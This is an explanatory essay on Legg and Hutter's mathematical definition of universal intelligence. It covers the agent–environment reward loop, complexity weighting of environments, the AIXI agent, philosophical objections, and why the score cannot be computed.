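# Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure and whether intelligence requires embodiment

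## What did Legg and Hutter set out to define?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed at IDSIA, a Swiss institute for artificial intelligence research, and published in full in 2007. It gives every agent, meaning anything that receives information and chooses actions, a single number for how much it can achieve across infinitely many possible surroundings and tasks, with the simpler ones counting for more. No computer program can calculate this number. The definition treats an agent purely as a rule for turning inputs into outputs, with no body and no place in the world it acts on.

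### Why human tests would not do

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted one definition to cover humans, dogs, flies and robots, along with "disembodied" systems such as chat-bots and prediction algorithms. They accepted IQ tests for people because the scores are stable over time and predict academic success. But a modern IQ score compares a person with a population whose average is set at 100, and machines have no stable population to compare against. Some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the average would shift with every advance in technology, so Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale.

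The contents of IQ tests are also poorly suited to machines. Memory and arithmetic tasks are informative about people but reveal almost nothing about computers. A program could even earn a respectable IQ score by combining separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns, and verbal analogies, yet be nearly useless at anything else. Testers can safely assume that a person isn't just a collection of such routines.

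The best-known test of machine intelligence is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which a machine passes if human judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. Legg and Hutter object that the game tests humanness rather than intelligence. To pass, a machine has to fake typing errors and hide its speed at arithmetic. In at least one case, judges mistook a person for a machine, and one explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

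Animal research was a better model because researchers already have to compare creatures with different senses. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a badly chosen test can underrate them. Researchers also can't explain a task to a rat, so they have to reward the right behaviour. Legg and Hutter adopted the use of rewards but did not measure intelligence by biological success, noting that if survival or number of offspring counted, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

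Legg and Hutter set out to define a general concept of intelligence, with human intelligence as one instance. Fievet (2005), in *Measuring the intelligence of a machine*, quotes Legg describing the project this way to a magazine audience. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) argues for a mathematical definition because making a vague notion precise has usually advanced a field a great deal, citing sets, temperature and infinity as precedents. He concedes that a model of human intelligence will probably be messy and that consciousness may never be open to formal treatment, but he claims to capture ideal rational behaviour, which he takes to be the essence of intelligence.

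### One sentence from seventy definitions

Legg and Hutter had been collecting informal definitions of intelligence for years. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains about 70 of them: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists, and 18 from AI researchers, including their own. The entries range from Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure to a statement signed by 52 experts that lists reasoning, planning, problem solving and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter looked for recurring features and settled on the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..."

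The word *agent* implies that intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with something outside itself. Almost every definition in the collection assumes at least this. The *environment* is whatever the agent faces, from a whole world to a game of tic-tac-toe.

The frequent talk of success, profit and adaptation implies *goals*, since none of these makes sense without something to succeed at. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. They leave the choice of goal open because people's goals differ.

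The phrase *wide range of environments* covers the emphasis on learning and new situations. An agent that knows its surroundings completely has nothing to learn, so it has to show intelligence in environments it could not have fully prepared for. The phrase also excludes narrow specialists. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but IBM's Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until its engineers rebuilt it.

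Legg and Hutter leave reasoning, memory, planning and language out of their definition because they regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. An agent that cannot plan will fail wherever success requires planning, so its overall performance will suffer. An alien or a machine might get the same results from capacities that humans lack, which a fixed list would miss.

The survey shows that the sentence is mainstream, but it doesn't show that the other definitions reduce to it. The argument in the full paper starts from ten definitions that Legg and Hutter picked because, in their view, these take a similar perspective. They deal separately with definitions that fit less easily. Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking, they say, and V. A. C. Henmon's "capacity for knowledge" raises the question of whether a library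 is intelligent. Some disagreements remain. The AI researcher R. R. Gudwin thinks that a tester must look at a system's internal design, while Legg and Hutter say that good performance in many environments is all that matters. They also admit that it is hard to call any one definition objectively correct. They added the mathematics to a definition much like one David Fogel gave in 1995, which described as intelligent any system that adapts its behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments.

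### The agent came first

The mathematics predates the sentence. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) described an idealised agent that he later called AIXI. It combines decision theory, which identifies the best action for someone who knows the relevant probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of how to make predictions without knowing them. The paper also contains an "intelligence order relation", which ranks agents by their expected reward and, by construction, puts AIXI at the top.

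*A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005), a two-page conference paper, gave the sentence in almost its final form, with "general ability" where later versions have "ability". *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) derived the sentence from six expert definitions and set out the formal version. The long 2007 paper added the comparison with psychology and with rival tests.

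In 2007, Legg and Hutter moved from expert opinion to a one-sentence definition to a formula, which reverses part of the actual history. They acknowledge that the formula derives from the order relation, which Hutter had built to reflect the equations for AIXI. The 2007 argument may still be sound, but AIXI's highest possible score is not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence.

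### The interaction loop

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter needed a minimal picture of an agent at work. In their picture an agent and an environment take turns sending each other signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, the environment sends the next observation and reward, and so on without end. With *o* for observation, *r* for reward and *a* for action, the whole history is a string:

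o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

Each signal comes from a finite set. For example, a thermostat-like agent might observe "cold", "warm" or "hot". Each reward is a number between 0 and 1.

The agent, written π, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment, written μ, is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The definitions specify nothing else about either, so an algorithm that prints the digits of a number and a person pressing keys on a keyboard both qualify as agents.

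The agent learns its goal through reward. Building the goal in beforehand would tie each agent to one task, and stating it in words would require the agent to understand language, which would rule out even a cat or a dog. A reward signal avoids both problems. In a narrow sense, every agent then has the same goal, to collect as much reward as it can, but in a broader sense the goal varies with the environment, since one environment might reward winning a game and another solving a puzzle. Specifying the environment completely therefore also specifies the goal, which is convenient for testing.

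Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop between agent and environment with a Two Coins Game. In each round, two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The player wins both coins for a correct guess and otherwise nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0.

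With fair coins, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The best strategy is therefore to guess 1 every time, which earns 50 cents a round on average, against 25 cents for always guessing 0 or always guessing 2. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and exactly one head in 32%, so always guessing 1 earns an average of 32 cents a round and always guessing 2 earns 64. Guessing 2 becomes the better choice once each coin's chance of heads passes two thirds. A player who keeps count of past results would notice the bias after a while and switch to guessing 2.

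The fair game and the biased game are different environments in Legg and Hutter's terms, and the player does not know at the start which one it is in. The fixed rule "always guess 1" is optimal in one and poor in the other. The counting player can do well in both, though it may make a few bad guesses early on. This is about the simplest example of achieving goals in a range of environments.

### Turing machines, programs and Kolmogorov complexity

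Legg and Hutter used the theory of computation to decide which environments "a wide range" includes and how much each one counts, since there are infinitely many.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules that determines what the head does next. Given enough time, it can carry out any procedure that an ordinary computer can. All the other general models of computation proposed so far have turned out to be equally powerful. Legg and Hutter rely on this equivalence when they claim that their measure doesn't depend on any particular culture or species.

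Some Turing machines, called universal machines, can simulate every other Turing machine. A universal machine reads a description of another machine and that machine's input from its tape, then produces the output the other machine would have produced. The description is a program, a string of 0s and 1s whose length is measured in bits, one for each digit.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal machine. That machine is the reference machine, U. For a string x,

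K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where l(p) is the length in bits of the program p. The idea dates from the 1960s, when Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the information in an object this way and Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin developed closely related work.

A program that prints a trillion zeros needs only an instruction to print 0, a loop, and the number one trillion, which takes 40 bits to write in binary, so a few hundred bits would probably be enough. If the trillion digits came from coin tosses instead, they would almost certainly have no pattern. The best program could then do little more than contain the whole string and print it, so it would be about a trillion bits long.

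We can prove by counting that most strings are of this second kind. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 strings with fewer than n bits, so there are too few shorter programs for every n-bit string to have its own. Fewer than one in 500 n-bit strings has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

A different reference machine would give different lengths, but the difference is never more than the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. That program's length is the same for every string, though it can be large.

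An environment can be simple even when its outcomes are random. A record of a trillion rounds of the Two Coins Game would be hugely complex, but the game's rule is short. Each coin has an even chance of heads, and the player wins if the guess matches the number of heads. Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of μ, the rule that gives the probabilities, rather than the complexity of the individual outcomes. They include every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, and they think this limit excludes little, because no law in standard physics falls outside it.

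### Having no body and being outside the world

An agent in this framework may lack embodiment in two separate senses.

Embodiment ordinarily means having a physical body that senses and acts in the physical world. A warehouse robot is embodied in this sense, unlike a chess program. The interaction loop fits both, since an observation can be a camera image or a board position, and an action can be a motor command or a chess move. Legg and Hutter regard it as a strength that their definition doesn't restrict what sensors or limbs an agent has, or require it to have any.

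Embeddedness means being part of the environment. The environment computes an embedded agent, limits the resources it can use, and can change it. A chat-bot is embedded even though it has no body. It runs on chips in some building and draws electric power, and an engineer there can edit it or switch it off. (Hutter uses the word more loosely, for an agent that someone has placed in an environment.)

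In Legg and Hutter's mathematics, no agent is embedded in its environment, whether or not it has a body. The agent's rule π and the environment's rule μ are separate objects that exchange signals. The agent can learn, because its actions depend on the whole history, but nothing that happens in μ can overwrite π or make it run out of memory. This is also true of a robot. If π is the control software, then the wheels and camera belong to μ, and the software is still outside μ.

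Legg and Hutter deliberately left resource limits out of their definition. Several definitions they collected, including those of Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, make limited resources part of what intelligence means. Legg and Hutter call this addition either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if limits are unavoidable in reality, the definition need not mention them, and if a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem solving would not count as more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller.

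Legg and Hutter also noticed that the boundary between agent and environment matters for reward. In people, reward is largely internal. The pain of touching something hot, for example, arises in the person who touches it. They wrote in 2006 that reward might therefore belong to the agent, but that an agent with complete control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the framework meaningless. They thought the most accurate arrangement would add a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they put that system inside the environment, where in their mathematics the agent can influence it only through its actions.

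## How does the formula score an agent?

Legg and Hutter's formula multiplies an agent's expected reward in each environment by a weight, then adds up the results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over E, the set of all computable environments. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ in bits. Most of the formula matches the sentence it came from. V expresses the ability to achieve goals, E is the wide range of environments, and each environment includes its own goal. The weight has no counterpart in the sentence, so Legg and Hutter needed a separate argument for it.

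### Total reward with a ceiling of 1

An agent's score in one environment depends on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare a quick agent, which soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle, with an explorer, which averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the quick agent has earned a total of about 90 and the explorer 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and leads from then on.

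The standard way to settle such comparisons is discounting, which multiplies a reward *i* cycles away by γ^i for some number γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 at ten cycles away and 0.004 at a hundred. An agent with this discount effectively plans 1/(1 − γ) = 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected a fixed γ because, for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They also wanted a single definition of intelligence, and each choice of γ would produce a different one.

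E contains only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the expected total is always between 0 and 1 and no discount is necessary. Legg and Hutter considered discounting rewards by 1/i², which makes an agent look ahead about as far as it has already lived, but settled on this simpler restriction.

This rule excludes the Two Coins Game as described earlier, because a dollar for every correct guess adds up without limit. A version that pays 2^(−k) dollars for a correct guess in round *k* would qualify. With fair coins, always guessing 1 has a value of 1/2 in that version. But half of all the money is available in the first round, and a player who needs ten rounds to notice a bias can win less than a thousandth of it afterward. The preference for early reward is now in the environments instead of the formula, as Legg and Hutter acknowledge. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial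 Intelligence*, writes the discount back into the formula to make clear that the sum is finite.

### Which environments count, and how much

Legg and Hutter restrict E to computable environments, though they would have liked to include every possible environment. Most probability rules have no finite description, so nobody could run them on a computer to test an agent, and they would contain little structure for an agent to learn. The restriction excludes these rules and still leaves infinitely many environments, with no upper limit on complexity. If physicists ever found an uncomputable process in nature, Legg and Hutter would expect to rebuild the definition on a stronger model of computation.

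Infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. To decide which should count for more, Legg and Hutter note that many different environments could have produced the history an agent has seen. They then apply Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but it gives 58 for k = 5. Testers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

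Occam's razor can also fail. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. The player keeps the note after a "Yes" and loses it after a "No". By the 13th note, an intelligent player has settled on "Yes", but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says "Yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might survive by luck. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for using Occam's razor, so it should give simple environments more weight.

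Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, because a bit has two possible states. If someone wrote a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular program of *n* bits would be 2^(−n). Legg and Hutter also use a reference machine on which no complete program is the beginning of another one. This guarantees that all the weights together add up to at most 1, so Υ lies between 0 and 1 too. (Strictly, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the position of μ in a fixed list of environments.)

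Bruce Edmonds argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that all algorithms perform equally well on average when all problems are weighted equally. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally.

Some critics accept the sum but not the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports defining intelligence as performance in decision making across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Occam's razor advises an agent to guess the simplest explanation, which works only if the environments the agent meets tend to be simple. The formula ensures that this advice works by giving simple environments most of the weight. This is a reasonable choice, but it is an assumption about which environments matter and doesn't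 follow from the one-sentence definition.

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies a second assumption, that performances in different environments are comparable enough to add together. Legg and Hutter allow some flexibility about the weights. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), they suggest that a tester who wants the score to reflect knowledge of the world could measure each environment's complexity relative to background information, such as Wikipedia. An environment that takes a long description from scratch might need only a short one for someone who has Wikipedia, and it would then count for more.

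### Why complexity is not difficulty

Legg and Hutter point out that a complex environment can be easy. In their example, actions and observations are related in intricate ways, but the reward is always as high as possible whatever the agent does. An agent that does nothing therefore gets a perfect result.

An environment can also be simple but hard. For example, it might have 1,024 buttons, only one of which gives a reward. Specifying that button takes ten bits, but an agent that doesn't know which one it is has to try about 500 buttons on average to find it.

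Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the environment works, not to strategies for collecting reward. A low weight therefore doesn't mean an environment is hard, and an agent gets extra credit for solving a hard problem only if the problem also has a short description. Environments that give every agent the same reward raise all scores equally, so they don't affect the ranking.

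### A toy case with three environments

In a hypothetical example with only three environments, whose complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, the weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist achieves nothing in the two simpler environments and performs perfectly in the most complex one. A generalist does well in the two simpler environments and poorly in the third.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
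|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | | **0.031** | **0.331** |

The generalist scores 0.225 + 0.1 + 0.00625, or about 0.331, out of a possible 0.406. The complexity weights give it a lead of more than ten to one. With equal weights, it would still win, but only by 0.63 to 0.33, or about two to one.

The same weights can give a narrow agent a higher score than a broader one. An agent with a value of 0.7 in the 2-bit environment and zero in the other two scores 0.175, while an agent that is perfect in the other two and gets zero in the 2-bit environment scores 0.156. The formula has no separate term for breadth. An agent scores high by doing well in environments that together carry much of the weight, and breadth helps because each complex environment carries little weight on its own.

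### A ladder of agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula against intuition by ranking a series of increasingly capable agents. The lowest-ranked agent acts at random. Its score is low because it exploits no regularity, however simple, but it isn't zero because some environments reward any action.

Deep Blue, the chess computer, has a very high value in the chess environment but a very low overall score. Chess has a tiny weight because a program for it needs far more bits than programs for the simplest environments, and Deep Blue is useless at everything else.

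The next agent is a basic learner. It keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the highest average, and otherwise it acts at random. Many environments have some structure that even this agent can use, so Legg and Hutter place it above both the random agent and Deep Blue.

The basic learner fails in an environment where the only actions are "up" and "down" and the agent observes nothing but its reward. In cycle *k* the agent receives 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before, and nothing otherwise. The best strategy is to alternate, but the basic learner's table doesn't record the previous action. A learner that records the last two actions, observations and rewards can learn to alternate.

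This longer memory doesn't help in the playground slide environment. At the bottom of the slide, the agent can rest, which earns 2^(−k−4), where k is the cycle number, or climb, which earns nothing. After climbing, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and earns 2^(−k) for that cycle. An agent that looks only at the next reward will usually rest. If the first move counts as cycle 1, resting forever earns a total of 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity earns 1/3. Legg and Hutter's last simple agent keeps the two-step memory and chooses the action with the highest estimated reward over the next two cycles, so it learns to climb.

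Most people would expect this order, but Legg and Hutter argue for it informally and don't calculate the sums. The order can reverse in particular environments. In the alternating game, a random agent changes its action half the time, whereas the basic learner mostly repeats whichever action has the better record, so the random agent may well do better. An agent with a longer memory has more table entries to fill, so it learns more slowly in environments where a short memory is enough. Legg and Hutter claim only that the more flexible agent scores higher in general, and they admit that more complex agents are difficult to compare. They don't know where humans belong in the order. The human brain is specialised for human senses, and they suggest that it might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

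### AIXI, the highest scorer

The agent with the highest possible score follows from the formula in two steps. The first is to merge all the environments into one. Write *e* for an observation together with its reward, and define a mixture environment ξ whose probabilities are the weighted sum of the probabilities in every environment:

ξ(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ)

Expected reward is a sum of rewards times probabilities, so an agent's expected reward in ξ is exactly its weighted total over all the separate environments. In other words, Υ(π) = V(π, ξ). The second step is to find the agent that does best in this one environment. If *h* is the history so far and *r* is the reward contained in *e*, the best achievable future reward is

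V*(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) [ r + V*(h a e) ]

AIXI always takes the action *a* that reaches this maximum. It considers every possible next action, every observation and reward that might follow, every action it could take after that, and so on.

AIXI learns through the probabilities ξ(e | h, a). Each new observation changes the weights of the environments by Bayes' rule (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2017). This raises the weight of environments that gave a high probability to what just happened and lowers the weight of those that gave it a low one.

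Suppose AIXI had only two candidate environments, the fair Two Coins Game and the version in which each coin lands heads 80% of the time. Suppose also that the fair game's program is two bits shorter (an invented figure), so the fair game starts with four times the weight. Two heads are 2.56 times as likely in the biased game (64% against 25%), so one round with two heads lowers the ratio of the fair game's weight to the biased game's from 4 to about 1.6, and AIXI still guesses 1. After a second such round, the ratio is about 0.6. AIXI then switches to guessing 2, which has a 49% chance of being right, against 39% for guessing 1.

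Legg and Hutter cite strong theorems about AIXI, an uncomputable agent, as evidence that agents with high Υ are powerful, but the theorems are weaker evidence than they seem.

The measure is defined so that AIXI gets the maximal score, provided that both use the same reference machine. This is enough for authors who only need a name for the top of the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, treats intelligence as a continuum measured by the Legg-Hutter score, with AIXI as its endpoint by definition.

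AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves this by contradiction. If another agent did, it would have a higher weighted total than AIXI, because every environment has a positive weight, but AIXI's total is the maximum. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's exposition of AIXI, treats Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for an optimal agent.

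Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival acts differently from a foolish agent at some point, some computable environment leads both agents to that point and then rewards only the foolish agent's choice, so the rival does worse there.

A stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality, requires that switching to any other agent lose at least as much in some environments as it gains in others, after weighting. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent has this property if and only if it has the maximal score, so the property adds no independent support.

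Legg and Hutter's most impressive claim in 2007 was that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can. Some environments are excluded because an agent can make mistakes it cannot undo. If one of two unmarked doors leads to endless reward and the other to none, no agent can be sure of choosing correctly. But *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) attributes the convergence result to a variant of AIXI. According to Leike and Hutter, Laurent Orseau later proved that AIXI itself does not become optimal in all computable environments, even in the long run. They add that, without further assumptions about the reference machine, nobody can guarantee that AIXI will succeed even in standard problems such as choosing between slot machines with unknown odds.

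AIXI explores too little. It tries an unfamiliar action only if its current weights make the action look worthwhile, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct a mistaken belief. It learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it avoids. Other researchers have added deliberate exploration, and the resulting agents can learn to act optimally where AIXI does not. Yet by definition none of them scores higher than AIXI, so an agent can have the maximum Υ and never learn the best way to act in some environments.

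### What happens inside the agent

Υ depends only on what an agent does, but many philosophers think that intelligence also depends on how the agent does it. Ned Block made the best-known case for this view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that converses like an intelligent person by looking up its replies in a table, which stores a sensible reply for every stage of every possible conversation up to a certain length. The table would be too large to build, since even 1,000 characters of text in a 27-character alphabet can be written in about 10^1,431 ways. But the machine is logically possible, and Block thinks it would have no intelligence. He denies that this is prejudice in favour of humans, since Martians whose minds worked very differently from ours could still be intelligent.

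Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. An agent with a very high Υ can solve a huge range of problems, which is what they want to measure. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence* they add that Block's argument applies to any test based only on external behaviour, which includes most intelligence tests.

A table built only for conversation would score low for the same reason as Deep Blue, but one that covered many environments would not. An agent's signals come from finite sets, so only finitely many histories can occur in its first *n* cycles, and a finite table can list an action for each one. Leike and Hutter prove, for discounted rewards, that two agents that act alike for the first *n* cycles differ in value by at most the share of reward still to come. Similar reasoning applies when total reward has a ceiling. A large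 enough table can therefore come arbitrarily close to the score of any agent, including AIXI. Legg and Hutter concede in their reply that Υ is no evidence about how a system works, so it does not define intelligence for anyone who uses the word to describe a way of thinking.

One can resist Block's argument and still use behaviour to judge intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of the nature of its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. David Dowe proposed that the Turing test also require the machine to hold a compressed representation of its subject, which would exclude look-up tables. Legg and Hutter mention Dowe's idea but add no such requirement to their definition.

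A harder case for them is an agent that always acts to minimise expected reward, which *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* calls AIXI's twin sister. It needs the same predictions and planning as AIXI, yet it has the lowest possible score, below an agent that acts at random. Legg and Hutter anticipate this when they call the random agent the least intelligent of those not actively trying to do badly. The exception is sensible, but it depends on what an agent is trying to do, which the formula doesn't include. Υ therefore measures the ability to get reward only in agents that pursue it.

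John Searle's Chinese room raises a related objection about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese. People outside can't distinguish the answers from a native speaker's, but Searle argues that the person is only matching symbols and understands nothing. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding makes no difference to performance, it has no practical importance, and they aren't sure how anyone would define it. If it does make a difference in some well-defined situation, they argue, Υ already includes that situation and so partly measures understanding. They treat consciousness, emotion, creativity and free will the same way.

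Legg and Hutter don't dispute Searle's main point, that a system can perform well without understanding. They say this doesn't matter for building powerful machines. The second half of the dilemma doesn't make a high score a sign of understanding either. Even if understanding usually improves performance, an agent might reach the same score without it.

The last objection is that intelligence means doing well with limited resources. Pei Wang defines it as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) groups this definition with Legg and Hutter's because both treat intelligence as a relationship between an agent and its environment. But AIXI, which has the highest possible Υ, falls outside Wang's definition because it never lacks computing power, even though it often lacks knowledge.

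Υ doesn't measure how much computation an agent uses. In Legg and Hutter's interaction loop, the environment waits for the agent's next action, so an agent that thinks for a century before each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves instantly. Legg and Hutter regard resource limits as superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. But they also call intelligence per unit of computation a key goal of AI research, so they concede that computational efficiency is important. They point out that an agent can score higher by learning from less data, because it starts collecting reward sooner.

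Limits do affect the score if a tester fixes the time allowed for each move. A chess program with one second per move may choose better moves on a faster computer, and in Legg and Hutter's framework it is then a different agent with a different π. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) likewise scores an algorithm and its hardware together. It uses Legg and Hutter's formula but replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite set of tasks. Researchers can then compare the score with the power a system consumes, without making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence.

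## Why can the score not be computed?

Legg and Hutter say that Υ cannot be computed because it uses Kolmogorov complexity, K, which no program can compute. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) give the same reason in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* and trace the problem to programs that never stop running. The conclusion is right, but the uncomputability of K does not prove it by itself, because a sum can be computable even when its terms are not. For example, if *a* is an uncomputable number between 0 and 1, then 1 − *a* is also uncomputable, but the two add up to 1.

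### The shortest description

K(x) cannot be found by running every program that might print x and picking the shortest one that does, because some of these programs run forever. Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them (the halting problem), and a program that has run for a year without a result might still print x later. The difficulty remains even though the number of candidates is finite. Vitányi (2020) points out in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that a program that contains x and prints it sets an upper limit on the length.

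This rules out only the obvious method. The proof that every method fails comes from Berry's paradox, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) states in syllables. The paradox concerns "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less". Such a number must exist, since English has only finitely many descriptions that short. But the phrase itself describes the number in 19 syllables.

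Defining "described" as "printed by a program" removes the vagueness that one can blame for the paradox in English, and turns the paradox into a proof. Suppose some program computed K. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first one whose complexity is at least B bits. Such a string exists for every B because only finitely many programs are shorter than B bits.

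The second program consists of a search routine, whose length is the same for every B, and the number B itself. The program stores B in binary, preceded by one zero for every digit after the first, so that the reference machine can detect where B ends. This takes 2 log B + 1 bits, where log is the base-2 logarithm rounded down. If the search routine takes 10,000 bits and B is 20,000, then B takes 29 bits and the whole program takes 10,029. But the program prints a string that supposedly has no program shorter than 20,000 bits. This contradiction shows that no program computes K.

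Lower bounds on K are hard to get for the same reason. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* extends the argument to rule out any program that calculates lower bounds that are always correct and rise without limit, a theorem that *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) credits to Kolmogorov. Mathematical proof is also limited. For any consistent set of axioms, there is some number that the axioms cannot prove any particular string's complexity exceeds. *Randomness?* (2019) sketches the reason, which is that such a proof would identify the string and so provide a shorter description of it than its complexity allows.

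Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find, because the length of any program that prints x is one. Vitányi's procedure runs all the candidate programs for *t* steps and records the length of the shortest one that has printed x by then. As *t* grows, this length never increases and eventually settles at K(x), but we can't tell from the procedure when it has.

### From the weights to the sum

K is uncomputable in the sense that no single program gives the right answer for every string, though for any one string the answer is a whole number that a trivial program can print. Υ(π) has infinitely many digits, so it can be uncomputable even for a single agent. Computing it would require a program that, given any number *n*, returns a value within 2^(−n) of Υ(π), and no such program exists for any computable agent.

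The proof starts with environments in which the agent's behaviour makes no difference. The environment moves first in Legg and Hutter's loop, so it can pay a reward of 1 before the agent has done anything, and nothing afterwards. Let ν₁ be an environment that does this and flashes a light in cycle 1, let ν₂ flash the light in cycle 2, and so on. A program can list these environments forever. Every agent has a value of 1 in each of them, so together they contribute the same amount to every agent's score:

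W = Σ 2^(−K(νᵢ))

Suppose a program could compute W to any accuracy. Then, for any *n*, another program could carry out this search:

1. Run all possible programs side by side, giving each a few more steps in turn, and note whenever one of them outputs the position of some νᵢ in the fixed list of environments.
2. Credit that νᵢ with a weight of 2^(−l), where *l* is the length of the shortest program found for it so far. Its true weight is at least this much.
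3. Stop when the credited weights add up to within 2^(−n) of W.
4. Print the position of the first νᵢ for which no program has turned up.

The total is missing this last environment's weight, and less than 2^(−n) is missing altogether, so the environment's complexity must be at least *n* bits. But the environment can be specified by a fixed search routine and the number *n*, and *n* takes only about 2 log n bits to write down. For large *n* this is a contradiction, so W is uncomputable.

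The rest of the sum can't cancel this out. A program can simulate a computable agent in the other environments for more and more cycles. Rewards are never negative, so the expected reward over the cycles simulated so far never exceeds the agent's full value. Multiplying these expected rewards by the credited weights gives lower bounds that rise towards the rest of the sum.

Now suppose Υ(π) were computable. Subtracting a lower bound on the rest from Υ(π) would give an upper bound on W that falls towards W as the calculation continues. The credited weights already give lower bounds that rise towards W. A program could run both calculations until the bounds were as close as desired, which would make W computable. But W is not computable, so Υ(π) is not computable either.

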